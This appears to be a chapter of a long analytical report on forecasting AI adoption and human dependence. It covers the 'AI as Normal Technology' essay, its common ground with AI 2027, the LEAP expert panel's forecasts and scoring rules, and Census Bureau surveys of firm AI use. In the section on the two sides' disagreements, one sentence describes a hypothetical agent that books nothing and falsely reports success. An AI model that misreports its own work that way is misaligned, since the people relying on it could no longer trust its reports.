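To learn whether the law helps, she needs a second forecast for the countries that pass it, such as that their officials will catch at least 70% of planted errors. If officials everywhere catch about 40%, her warning about weak supervision was right, but the law did not fix the problem. Countries that pass such laws may already have had more careful officials, so she should compare how much each country's catch rate has changed since 2030. Jedlička expects the US, China and the European Union to adopt and regulate AI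 differently, which would make such comparisons possible.

The same wording works for forecasts that might fulfil themselves. A prediction about radiologists' skills could be limited to hospitals that keep training as many radiologists as they did in 2025. If skills declined in those hospitals, the cause could not be that the forecast had scared students away from the profession.

Duvenaud told 80,000 Hours that forecasts of what would follow from a particular policy are a public good that too few people supply. He and several colleagues are training language models only on text written before a given year, such as 1930, to see how well the models predict the headlines of later decades. They want to find methods that worked on the past and apply them to the future, but later information keeps getting into the old text. Conditional forecasts are also hard to test because we can observe only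 what followed from the policies that governments chose. Testing a prediction about a policy that a government rejected would require a similar country that chose it.

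## AI as normal technology: the forecast of slow adoption

The best-known forecast from people who doubt that society will lose control to AI is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025, two weeks after *AI 2027* came out. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic and social effects to be as profound as those of electricity and the internet, but to take decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They also mean "normal technology" as a prescription, because they think people can and should keep AI under control.

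### Four stages with different speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a research advance to its effect on society into four stages. The examples in the table come from Narayanan's slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, which are based on the essay.

| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Researchers improve what AI can do | Large language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas |
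| Applications | Developers turn methods into products | An AI code editor | Products have to improve through real use, where errors are costly |
| Early adoption | Individuals start to use the products | People creating simple apps with AI | Habits, and the time it takes to learn |
| Adaptation | Organisations, customs and laws change | Extreme personalisation | Regulation, and changes that many people must make together |

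The stages will almost certainly occur in the predicted order, since nobody can adopt a product before it exists. The forecast is therefore informative mainly for the delays it predicts between stages. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that faster progress in methods doesn't remove the obstacles at the later stages, so AI could pass every test researchers set while most organisations carried on much as before.

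Safety concerns slow adoption most where mistakes are serious. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. Most used decades-old statistical techniques, partly because complex models are hard to test. For example, the health software company Epic sold a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly "predicted" sepsis that doctors were already treating. Regulators enforce caution in many such fields, and Narayanan and Kapoor predict that slow diffusion "will continue to be the norm in high-consequence tasks."

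The need to learn from real mistakes also slows product development. The program AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing against itself. Driverless cars improved through a similar cycle of trial and correction, but the process took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely put thousands of unreliable cars on the road.

Organisations adopt AI slowly even when the risks are low. Much of what their staff know is not written down, so an AI system can't read it, and people need time to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use made up 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

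### More supervision, and possibly more dependence

As AI takes over more tasks, Narayanan and Kapoor expect a growing share of human work to consist of telling AI what to do and supervising it. Factory work has already changed in this way, from manual labour to monitoring assembly lines, programming robots and dealing with breakdowns. They favour audits, live monitoring and automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit. They don't expect people to approve every decision, because either the approval would become a formality or a less careful competitor would win.

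"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that market forces will drive most of this change, since AI that makes too many errors is bad for business. That is plausible for errors that customers notice, but less convincing when officials gradually stop catching wrong welfare decisions, because a government office doesn't lose customers when its checks get worse.

The forecast allows for dependence. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy described to Narayanan a future in which chief executives are in charge only on paper and let AI make all the decisions because their competitors do. Narayanan replied, "I think we're definitely headed for that world." He doubted that this was a safety risk and compared it to companies' reliance on the internet, without which none could compete today. He expected the change to take decades.

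Narayanan therefore accepts much of what the gradual disempowerment thesis predicts. He disagrees with its proponents mainly about speed and about whether people who rely on AI this heavily can still steer their institutions. Statistics showing slow adoption are relevant only to the disagreement about speed.

### Forty years of electric factories

The main historical precedent comes from *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), in which the economic historian Paul David asked why rapid innovation in computing and other fields had produced such disappointing gains in measured productivity. He compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity.

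According to History News Network's retelling of David's paper, electric light bulbs were available by 1879 and New York and London had generating stations by 1881, but an observer in 1900 would have found little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient. *The Productivity Paradox*, a wiki page and so a weaker source, says electricity supplied under 5% of the power driving factory machinery in 1900. Narayanan and Kapoor, citing David, say the benefits did not appear in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central station, which means until about 1920.

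The delay occurred because factories had been laid out for steam power. One huge engine drove all the machines through belts running at the same speed, so owners stacked the work on several floors around it. Owners who replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the belts gained little. The large gains came when owners rearranged whole factories around production lines, which also required different training, hiring and management.

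This precedent concerns productivity, but dependence can arrive much earlier. Suppose a factory owner in 1905 scrapped his steam engine and ran the old belts from an electric motor. The factory would be no more productive than before, yet a power cut would now stop it. Companies could likewise come to depend on AI years before economists find any benefit in the productivity figures.

### Software needs no new factories

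To use electricity, factory owners had to buy motors and rebuild, whereas a company can start using a new AI model over the internet on computers it already owns. Scott Alexander disputes six theses of *AI as Normal Technology* in the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the *AI 2027* side. The first thesis he disputes is that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists.

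In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that developers can now release a capability to hundreds of millions of people at once. But they think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because people still have to change how they work. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of people on ChatGPT used one on any given day.

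The same guide contains evidence against them. OpenAI then released GPT-5, which chose automatically when to use a thinking model, and use of these models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. Some apparently slow human adaptation may therefore be the result of poor product design, which a company can fix for everyone in a single update.

Companies might also need to reorganise less. If an AI system could do a person's whole job through the same email account and software, an employer could use it without redesigning the company. Unlike an electric motor, AI might also help with the redesign, for instance by writing the programs that connect it to a company's records. But these advantages do less to overcome legal limits, since a hospital would still need permission to let AI make treatment decisions.

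### What the two sides agreed on

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor and three *AI 2027* co-authors published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk. It followed a workshop where members of both groups spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

Both sides agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt, work independently and cooperate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply. Until then, they expect industries to hand over tasks to AI gradually and displaced workers to be able to switch to other tasks. They think the world in early 2029 will probably look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. The *AI 2027* side agrees with this "only barely", as its median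 dates for strong AGI were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

The two sides also agree that current AI should not have autonomous control over critical systems such as nuclear weapons or government decision-making, and both want independent audits and more transparency from AI companies.

Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the *AI 2027* side about what comes next, but both say that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal-technology view will have failed or stopped being useful. They also disagree about how long AI will remain unreliable. For example, a system asked to book a flight to Paris might go off task, book nothing and report success. The *AI 2027* side thinks developers will probably fix such flaws within ten years, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take much longer. Both sides said they were developing metrics to show in advance which forecast is right, but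 their joint text doesn't include any.

Because the two views' near-term expectations overlap, a few years without strong AGI would be only weak evidence against *AI 2027*. Suppose a reader considers the views equally likely. To use invented figures, suppose also that a supporter of *AI 2027* gives strong AGI a 30% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, and a supporter of the normal view gives it 1%. The reader's confidence in the *AI 2027* view should fall only from 50% to 41% (0.70/(0.70 + 0.99)) if strong AGI doesn't arrive by then, but rise to 97% (0.30/(0.30 + 0.01)) if it does.

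### What would count against slow adoption by 2030

Narayanan and Kapoor have said more than most forecasters about what would prove them wrong. The table lists observations that would count against their forecast if they occurred by the end of 2030. The threshold in the last row is illustrative, since they gave no number for that prediction.

| Observation | Basis | What graders must define |
|---|---|---|
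| Companies deploy strong AGI | Both sides, in the joint text | Which tasks "virtually everything" covers |
| A general assistant reliably handles email and books travel | Narayanan said this would be "a big shift" in 2025 or 2026 | An acceptable error rate |
| AI learns a real-world skill, such as driving, mostly in a laboratory | Narayanan called such experiments the most convincing | How much real-world practice "mostly" allows |
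| AI companies let AI run teams and spend large sums across many areas | Narayanan said this would substantially change his views | Who checks the companies' internal records |
| AI clearly beats trained teams at forecasting events such as elections | Prediction in the April 2025 essay | Which tools the human teams may use |
| AI is clearly better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests | Prediction in the April 2025 essay | Which acts are against a person's interests |
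| A quarter of US hospitals let AI make treatment decisions without a clinician's review | Illustrative | Which decisions count, and who surveys the hospitals |

The result could depend on how terms are defined. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor note that people often give to charity voluntarily, so an AI that raised more donations than human fundraisers would probably not refute their forecast about persuasion.

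The forecasting prediction has already caused a dispute of this kind. Alexander argued that there is no reason to think evolution made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they count people's tools, including AI, as part of human ability. But if the human team may use the same AI as its opponent, AI can hardly ever win. Their original prediction mentions "simple automated tools", and a fair contest would need to specify which tools qualify.

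### Is "decades" any better than no date?

A critic could say that a forecast of "decades" is as hard to disprove as an undated warning, and some of Narayanan and Kapoor's statements support this criticism. They say that a technical breakthrough tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view. They decline to describe 2035 or 2045. They also say that their core claim is "almost tautological" to many readers, and that it is a causal account of how technology affects society, not a prediction of any particular impact.

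They have good reasons for some of this. Their forecast is about the use of AI, so a laboratory breakthrough would not contradict it. Narayanan also told Cotra that even when no single question captures a worldview, forecasters can test it by collecting many indicators and judging how well it fits them. This is reasonable if the forecaster fixes the indicators and their weights in advance.

Still, the charge goes too far, because a forecast that change will take decades would be proved wrong if change came quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement (AI systems improving their own design). Their forecast is much harder to refute if change is slow. They gave no latest date, so if AI has had little effect by 2060, they can say that adaptation is taking longer than expected.

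"AI as Normal Technology" also sets no threshold for a "transformative" effect. It could, for example, predict that American output per hour worked will not grow by more than 4% a year for three consecutive years before 2035, but will have done so by 2060. The forecast would then be wrong if such growth came before 2035 or had not come by 2060.

### What both sides made of 2026

In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology* discussed the journalist Derek Thompson's reading of the US economy. Thompson found average growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable to automation. He concluded that the economic picture so far fitted a normal technology. The payroll records that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied also fit that conclusion, except for the youngest workers in exposed jobs. This evidence doesn't distinguish between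 the two forecasts, because *AI 2027* also expects gradual economic effects before strong AGI.

Thompson was much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their argument for slow change doesn't cover misuse, since an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They rely instead on strengthening society's defences, and admit that the transition won't be smooth by default.

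In their joint text, both sides underestimated how long AI could work on its own, at least on some software tasks. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods." Six months later, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the claim because the "single prompt" ran to thousands of lines and Google had released neither the code nor the logs, so nobody could check whether the agents had copied existing software. But they also wrote that the experiment added to mounting evidence that agents can do certain kinds of tasks for very long periods with little or no human help.

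The AI Futures Project read 2026 differently. In August it raised its estimate of how fast events were moving compared with *AI 2027*. Both readings could be right, because the estimate mostly covers AI's abilities and the companies building it, while Thompson looked at the wider economy.

Reliability would be a better test, because the two sides expect it to improve at different speeds. The Berkman Klein Center (2026) reported in February that Kapoor and Narayanan had co-written a paper proposing that developers measure agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, since reliability lags behind. Suppose an agent completes 90% of errands correctly. If it fails on the same 10% every time, its owner can learn to do those herself and delegate the rest. If the failures are random, she can't safely delegate any errand without checking the result.

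## An expert panel's forecasts of reliance on AI for 2027, 2030 and 2040

Neither Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption nor *AI 2027* includes probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute has been asking experts for probabilities since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the project, known as LEAP, and reports its first three surveys. The paper's co-authors include Narayanan and Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research gave many reasons to doubt experts' forecasts.

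### Who answers, and in what form

The panel has 339 experts, of whom 119 work on AI policy, 76 are computer scientists, 76 work in the AI industry and 68 are economists. For comparison, the institute also surveys about 1,400 members of the American public and 60 superforecasters, people who predicted unusually well in earlier forecasting contests. It plans to run the surveys monthly for at least three years and repeat some questions yearly, which will show how the same people change their minds.

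People who agree to join such a panel may differ from those who decline. Of the experts who took part, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with close links to AI safety, compared with 14% of those the institute invited. Murphy and colleagues corrected for this by giving the experts with such ties less weight, and the results hardly changed. They can't correct for attitudes that nobody recorded, such as enthusiasm about AI.

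Each panelist usually forecasts a quantity by giving its 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. For example, a panelist might answer 9%, 18% and 28% for the share of work hours in which Americans will use generative AI in 2030. This means she thinks there is a 25% chance that the share will be 9% or lower, a 50% chance that it will be 18% or lower, and a 25% chance that it will be above 28%. Respondents to the World Economic Forum's survey could not express this uncertainty.

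Percentiles also require a measurable quantity. Over 80% of respondents in Elon University's 2026 canvassing said that AI will play a "significantly larger role", but that phrase sets no threshold. If AI use rises from 4% of work hours to 8%, one reader could call its role significantly larger because it has doubled, while another could disagree because people still work 92% of their hours without it.

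### The median forecasts

The table gives the median expert forecast on three quantities, all for the United States.

| Quantity | Baseline | Median expert forecast | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which people use generative AI | 4.1% in late 2024 | 8% in 2027, 18% in 2030 | Adoption |
| Adults who use AI for companionship at least once a day | 6% in July 2025 | 15% in 2030, 30% in 2040 | Adoption |
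| Ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% in late 2024 | 20% in 2030 | Delegation |

None of these three numbers measures dependence. A man who talks to an AI companion every evening might struggle without it, or he might ring a friend instead. The experts also predict how far each number will rise, but not whether one rise will lead to another. LEAP therefore has the thresholds, dates and data sources that a staged forecast needs, but not the order of stages.

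Superforecasters expect driverless cars to provide 8% of ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the public expects 12%, compared with the expert panel's 20%. A fairly small difference in growth rate accounts for the gap between 20% and 8%. The institute estimated the baseline by dividing Waymo's rides in April 2025, about 36,000 a day, by 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day nationwide. From that baseline, the driverless share would have to double about every 11 months to reach 20% by the end of 2030, and about every 14 months to reach 8%.

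The panel's forecast for white-collar jobs may be a better test of the experts' knowledge, because it departs from the trend. The median expert expects employment in six white-collar occupations, including law and software development, to grow by 2% between January 2025 and the end of 2030, and three quarters of the experts forecast 5% or less. Extending the recent trend would give 6.8%. Even if growth slows as forecast, that will not show that AI slowed it, because the institute didn't ask about causes.

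### How much the experts disagree

For work hours in 2030, a quarter of the experts gave a median of 9% or less, and another quarter gave 30% or more. Individual experts were unsure as well. To combine the two kinds of variation, Murphy and colleagues fitted a curve to each expert's percentiles and mixed all the curves together. Half of the resulting distribution lies between 7.3% and 34.6%. They then divided its variance into two parts:

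Total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

Suppose two experts have mean forecasts of 10% and 30%, each with a standard deviation of 5 points. Their individual uncertainty contributes 5² = 25 to the total variance and their disagreement contributes 10² = 100, so disagreement accounts for 80% of it. In the real forecasts of work hours in 2030, disagreement accounts for 47%, and across all LEAP questions of this kind it accounts for 51%.

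The forecasts vary so widely that a single result can hardly refute the panel. Americans could use AI in 8% of their work hours or in 34%, and either outcome would fall within the middle half of the distribution, although the workplaces would be very different. For driverless trips in 2030, the middle half is even wider, from 6.9% to 46.2%. Many results together would be more informative. If a panelist is well calibrated, about half of all outcomes should fall between her 25th and 75th percentiles. If only a fifth do, she was probably overconfident, even if she can explain each miss.

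### How to score a percentile

The institute uses the Brier score for yes-or-no questions, but percentiles need another rule. Let *q* be the percentile written as a fraction, *f* the forecast and *x* the outcome:

- If the outcome is above the forecast, loss = *q* × (*x* − *f*)
- If the outcome is below the forecast, loss = (1 − *q*) × (*f* − *x*)

Lower is better. Suppose that Americans use AI in 25% of their work hours in 2030. The panelist who wrote 9%, 18% and 28% would have these losses:

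| Percentile | Forecast | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25th | 9% | 0.25 × (25 − 9) | 4.00 |
| 50th | 18% | 0.50 × (25 − 18) | 3.50 |
| 75th | 28% | 0.25 × (28 − 25) | 0.75 |

Her total is 8.25. A more confident colleague with the same median, who wrote 16%, 18% and 20%, would lose 9.50. If the outcome were exactly 18%, the colleague would lose only 1.00, compared with her 4.75. A narrow range thus lowers the loss when it contains the outcome but can raise it when it doesn't.

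The loss also gives panelists a reason to be honest. Suppose a panelist believes there is a 25% chance that the outcome will be below 9%, and considers raising her 25th percentile from 9% to 10%. The change adds 0.75 to her loss if the outcome is below 9% and subtracts 0.25 if it is above 10%. The expected increase is about 0.25 × 0.75 and the expected decrease about 0.75 × 0.25. These are equal, so she gains nothing by moving away from what she believes. A larger move would raise her expected loss.

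### The study that decides comes later

These calculations assume that the outcome is known, but the institute has not settled which study will provide the figure for work hours. Its first choice is a future edition of a survey-based study from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. If no new edition appears, it will choose "a similar study", and if it finds none acceptable, the panelists who made the forecasts will estimate the true figure themselves.

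Suppose that the St. Louis study ends and two others could replace it, one reporting 12% and the other 25% because they count hours differently. The median expert forecast was 18% and the public's was 10%. If the 12% study is used, the public has the lower loss, 1.0 compared with the experts' 3.0. If the 25% study is used, the experts have the lower loss, 3.5 compared with the public's 7.5. The institute has said that the replacement should be a comparable national survey, which narrows the choice but doesn't settle it. Naming a second and third choice of study now would help.

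Panelists saw a baseline of 2% from an earlier version of the study, but the newest version gives a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. A forecast of 18% is nine times the baseline they saw but only about four times the new midpoint. A panelist who expected a ninefold increase would have forecast 37% from the new midpoint. Nobody knows how many panelists reasoned this way, so it is unclear what the median forecast would have been with the new baseline.

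### A share of panelists is not a probability

The institute also misdescribed one of its results. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and finds new cures for cancer by itself. The average expert's prediction for this scenario was 23%, which the original report presented as the probability that the scenario would happen.

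The two numbers can differ a great deal, as titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, she expects 90% of the panel to recognise it, and if it doesn't, she expects 20% of the panel to say "rapid" anyway. Her best prediction of the panel's vote, given that the institute scores it by squared error, is the weighted average:

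0.20 × 90% + 0.80 × 20% = 34%

An expert who considers rapid progress unlikely could therefore honestly answer 34%. The vote share is certain to match her own probability only if she trusts the whole panel to judge correctly. Some respondents probably gave their own probability by mistake, as one superforecaster admitted doing, so the 23% figure may combine answers to different questions.

The institute corrected the report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), which now gives 23% as the expected share of panelists. The institute's researchers defended the question because people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, while anyone can count the panel's votes. That is a good reason to ask about votes, but it doesn't justify leaving out the simpler question of whether progress will be rapid, and titotal proposes asking both. He also accepts that the error affects only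 one of 18 questions and doesn't invalidate the rest of the report.

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the mistake, also objected that even the slow scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher in some modern homes. A panelist who expects less than that by 2030 can only choose "slow", so the answers can't show how many experts think AI will nearly stall.

### Early results on abilities, none yet on reliance

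By early October 2026, the institute does not appear to have published an overall scorecard or a result for work hours, although the first date for the work-hours question was 31 December 2025. The available evidence concerns AI's abilities, which the experts have tended to underestimate.

In a survey that closed in December 2025, panelists predicted the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports median expert forecasts of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The question has not formally resolved, but the institute says the final figure will be at least that high. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct solutions. The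 experts' forecasts were clearly too low, but the test is too small to show by how much.

The survey of April and May 2026 had a similar result. Panelists forecast METR's measure of the length of software task, in human working time, that AI can complete 80% of the time. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the figure was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, an increase equal to 84% of the growth the median expert had predicted for the whole period.

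Experts also underestimated AI progress in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, and superforecasters underestimated it even more, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. But the median forecasts in a different survey, covered in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, were mostly accurate for five tests related to AI research.

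Even if the experts underestimate results on the programming test, they may not be underestimating reliance. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, an expert's forecast could be far too low for the programming test and too high for work hours. Forecasts of adoption and delegation can be judged only against results on adoption and delegation.

On average, the panelists now expect AI to have a larger impact than they first forecast. In spring 2026 the institute repeated a question for the first time, asking how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast.

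### Will AI make people better at solving problems?

In the same survey, the institute asked a question closer to dependence, whether AI would make Americans better or worse at several things over the next 20 years. On solving problems, 72.7% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters chose "better", compared with 48.6% of the public. On making difficult decisions, 58.3% of experts and 36.9% of the public expected improvement, while 39% of the public expected people to get worse.

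These answers don't rule out lost skills, because people can do better with AI than they used to do alone and still do worse without it. One expert might therefore answer "better" and another "worse", even if they agreed on every fact. To learn what the panel thinks about dependence, the institute would have to specify whether it means people's performance with AI or without it.

Experts were more pessimistic about personal relationships, with 68.4% expecting people to become worse at forming meaningful ones. In the earlier survey, the median expert had expected daily use of AI companions to keep growing until 2040. A forecaster who believes in dependence would expect both trends, with people using AI companions more despite being harmed by them. But the institute didn't ask whether the companions would cause the decline, and people could also turn to AI because their relationships had already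 become worse.

### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a separate Forecasting Research Institute study by LEAP co-author Ezra Karger and several others, used conditional forecasts to study the American economy. It summarises the answers of 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. On average, the economists gave a 47% chance that moderate AI progress would best describe 2030 and a 14% chance that rapid progress would. They still expected the main economic figures to stay close to their historical trends, partly because earlier technologies had taken decades to raise productivity.

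When they assumed rapid progress, they instead expected labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62.6% in 2025 to 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050. They attributed about half of the decline, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. They also expected the richest 10% of Americans to own 80% of the country's wealth by 2050. If that many people left the labour force, researchers could properly test, for the first time, the disempowerment thesis's prediction that people lose influence as institutions stop needing their work.

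Conditional forecasts can reveal disagreements that an overall forecast hides. Suppose two economists both expect participation of 61% in 2030:

- The first gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects participation of 52% if it happens and 62% if it doesn't: 0.10 × 52 + 0.90 × 62 = 61.
- The second gives it a 50% chance and expects 60% if it happens and 62% if it doesn't: 0.50 × 60 + 0.50 × 62 = 61.

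The two economists make the same overall forecast but disagree about how fast AI will improve and how much that matters for jobs. If progress is rapid and participation is 60%, the second economist was right about the effect on jobs. Comparing only their overall forecasts could not have shown this.

But if the economists' 14% estimate for rapid progress is right, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to check their forecasts for that scenario. Somebody also has to decide which scenario 2030 most resembled, and a forecaster whose rapid-progress prediction failed could argue that progress had only been moderate. Forecasters could avoid that dispute by replacing the scenario with a measured condition, such as a score on a named test.

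Each added condition makes a forecast less likely to be tested. The economists predicted that a retraining programme would raise participation by one percentage point in the rapid scenario, but they gave only a 10% chance that the government would introduce it. If the programme's introduction is independent of the rapid scenario, which has a 14% chance, the chance that anyone can check this prediction is 0.14 × 0.10, or 1.4%.

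## Counting how much firms and workers use AI, and how much they delegate

Nobody can yet score the expert panel's forecast of work hours, but since September 2023 the US Census Bureau has been counting the firms that use AI. It publishes a new figure every two weeks and asks firms what they expect to do in six months, so forecasters can compare trends and firms' expectations with what happened. However, the Bureau has changed its question twice, and the first change alone could make it look as if a stage of adoption had been reached.

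### A survey of American employers

The figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026) describes a yearly sample of about 1.2 million businesses, split into six panels of about 200,000. The Bureau contacts one panel every two weeks, so each business is contacted every 12 weeks. The sample covers most private employers but leaves out farms, railways, religious organisations and a few other groups.

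Participation is voluntary. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2024) reports a response rate of about 16% in the first months. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that by late 2025 each survey received about 20,000 replies, roughly 10% of a panel. The Bureau adjusts for differences in response between states, industries and firm sizes, but it can't adjust for how interested a manager is in AI. The resulting bias is probably smaller than in a survey advertised as being about AI, because most of the 24 questions concern ordinary business conditions.

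The Bureau at first asked businesses whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services" during the previous two weeks. Since November 2025 it has asked about use "in any of its business functions", which also covers functions such as marketing and bookkeeping. The table's early figures come from Bonney and colleagues and from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation. The later ones come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, the consultancy Kent Applied's copy of the Bureau's data.

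| Question | Period | First value | Last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI "in producing goods or services" | September 2023 to September 2025 | 3.7% | 10% |
| AI "in any of its business functions" | November 2025 to 4 October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% |
| The same, with AI renamed "Super Intelligence" | 5 October to 1 November 2026 | 24.2% | 25.0% |

The latest value is therefore 25.0%, for the two weeks ending on 1 November 2026. In late July it was 21.8%.

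### A threshold crossed by a change of wording

Suppose a forecast says that widespread adoption begins when 15% of firms use AI. The Bureau's figure was 10% in September 2025 and 17.3% in November, after the survey's wording changed. A grader who overlooked the change would conclude that the stage had arrived that autumn. Poleg, in *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed*, estimates that use was growing by 4.4 percentage points a year under the old wording. At that rate, it would have reached 15% only in about November 2026.

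The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes the jump to firms reporting uses that the original question had missed. A little of it may be real growth, because a government shutdown interrupted the survey and left eight weeks between the last figure from the old question and the first from the new one. At 4.4 points a year, adoption would have grown 0.7 points in those eight weeks, and the new wording would account for the other 6.6 points.

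Analysts who want one continuous series can splice the two by adjusting the old figures to estimate how firms would have answered the new question. They could either add 6.6 points to each old figure or multiply it by 1.62, the ratio of 17.3% to the 10.7% that the old question would probably have given in November.

| Method | September 2023 | September 2025 | Growth from September 2023 to 4 October 2026 |
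|---|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 3.7% | 10.0% | 6.6-fold |
| Add 6.6 points | 10.3% | 16.6% | 2.4-fold |
| Multiply by 1.62 | 6.0% | 16.2% | 4.1-fold |

The two splices produce similar estimates for 2025 but very different estimates of how fast adoption grew. Neither fits every industry. Allen found that changing the question raised the figure by 7.5 points (159%) in manufacturing and by 10.6 points (47%) in professional services.

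Using data from elsewhere to splice two survey series can make the result less accurate. In Europe, the share of firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it in production. The St. Louis Fed calculated that the same relationship would put the share of American firms using AI for any purpose at 34% in early 2025 and 45% by October. In response to the new American question, 17% of firms reported using it. Part of the gap may come from the European survey listing eight specific technologies, which could remind managers of uses they would otherwise forget.

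Keeping the series separate and grading each forecast only on the wording it was made for is safer, but it means nobody can settle a forecast about the old question for any date after September 2025. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* describes a Census economist who opposed the change in wording for this reason. Ramp, which sells financial software, welcomed the change because work outside production matters too. The Bureau could have satisfied both sides by asking half of one panel the old question and half the new one. Even with a 10% response rate, it would have received about 10,000 answers to each.

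The second change followed an executive order that told federal agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recounts that on 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking firms about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results, the share answering "do not know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%, while "yes" fell from 24.6% to 24.2% and "no" from 65.8% to 61.9%. The new name may have confused people, but nobody has established the cause.

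These answers make it unclear whether adoption rose or fell. The share of all responding firms that reported using AI fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, but among firms that answered yes or no, it rose from 27.2% (24.6/90.4) to 28.1% (24.2/86.1). Resolution criteria for a forecast based on this survey should therefore specify which question to use and how to count "do not know" answers.

### What firms expected and what they did

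The survey's other question about AI is whether a business expects to use it in the next six months. The table compares several of these expectations with later results. The 2024 outcome, 5.7%, is inferred from Allen's report that use grew by 3.9 points, or 68%, in the year to September 2025.

| When firms answered | Expected share | Later share |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 6.6% by early autumn | About 5.7% in September 2024 |
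| Start of 2025 | About 9% | In line with expectations by the end of June |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | 22% | 21.1% on average from May to July 2026 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | 20% to 23% | 20.6% to 25.0% from June to 1 November 2026 |

The third expectation comes from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper by Bonney and colleagues, and the fourth from the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Firms' expectations were somewhat too high in 2024 and have been close since. The last comparison is the least certain, because the final two readings used the "Super Intelligence" question.

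Simple baselines did about as well as the firms' forecasts. In February 2024, 5.4% of firms were using AI. A forecaster who predicted no change would have missed the September figure by 0.3 points, while the firms missed it by 0.9. In the winter of 2025–26, 18% were using it. Adding half a year's growth at the old rate of 4.4 points a year gives 20.2%. The outcome was 21.1%, so this baseline and the firms' forecast of 22% each missed by 0.9 points.

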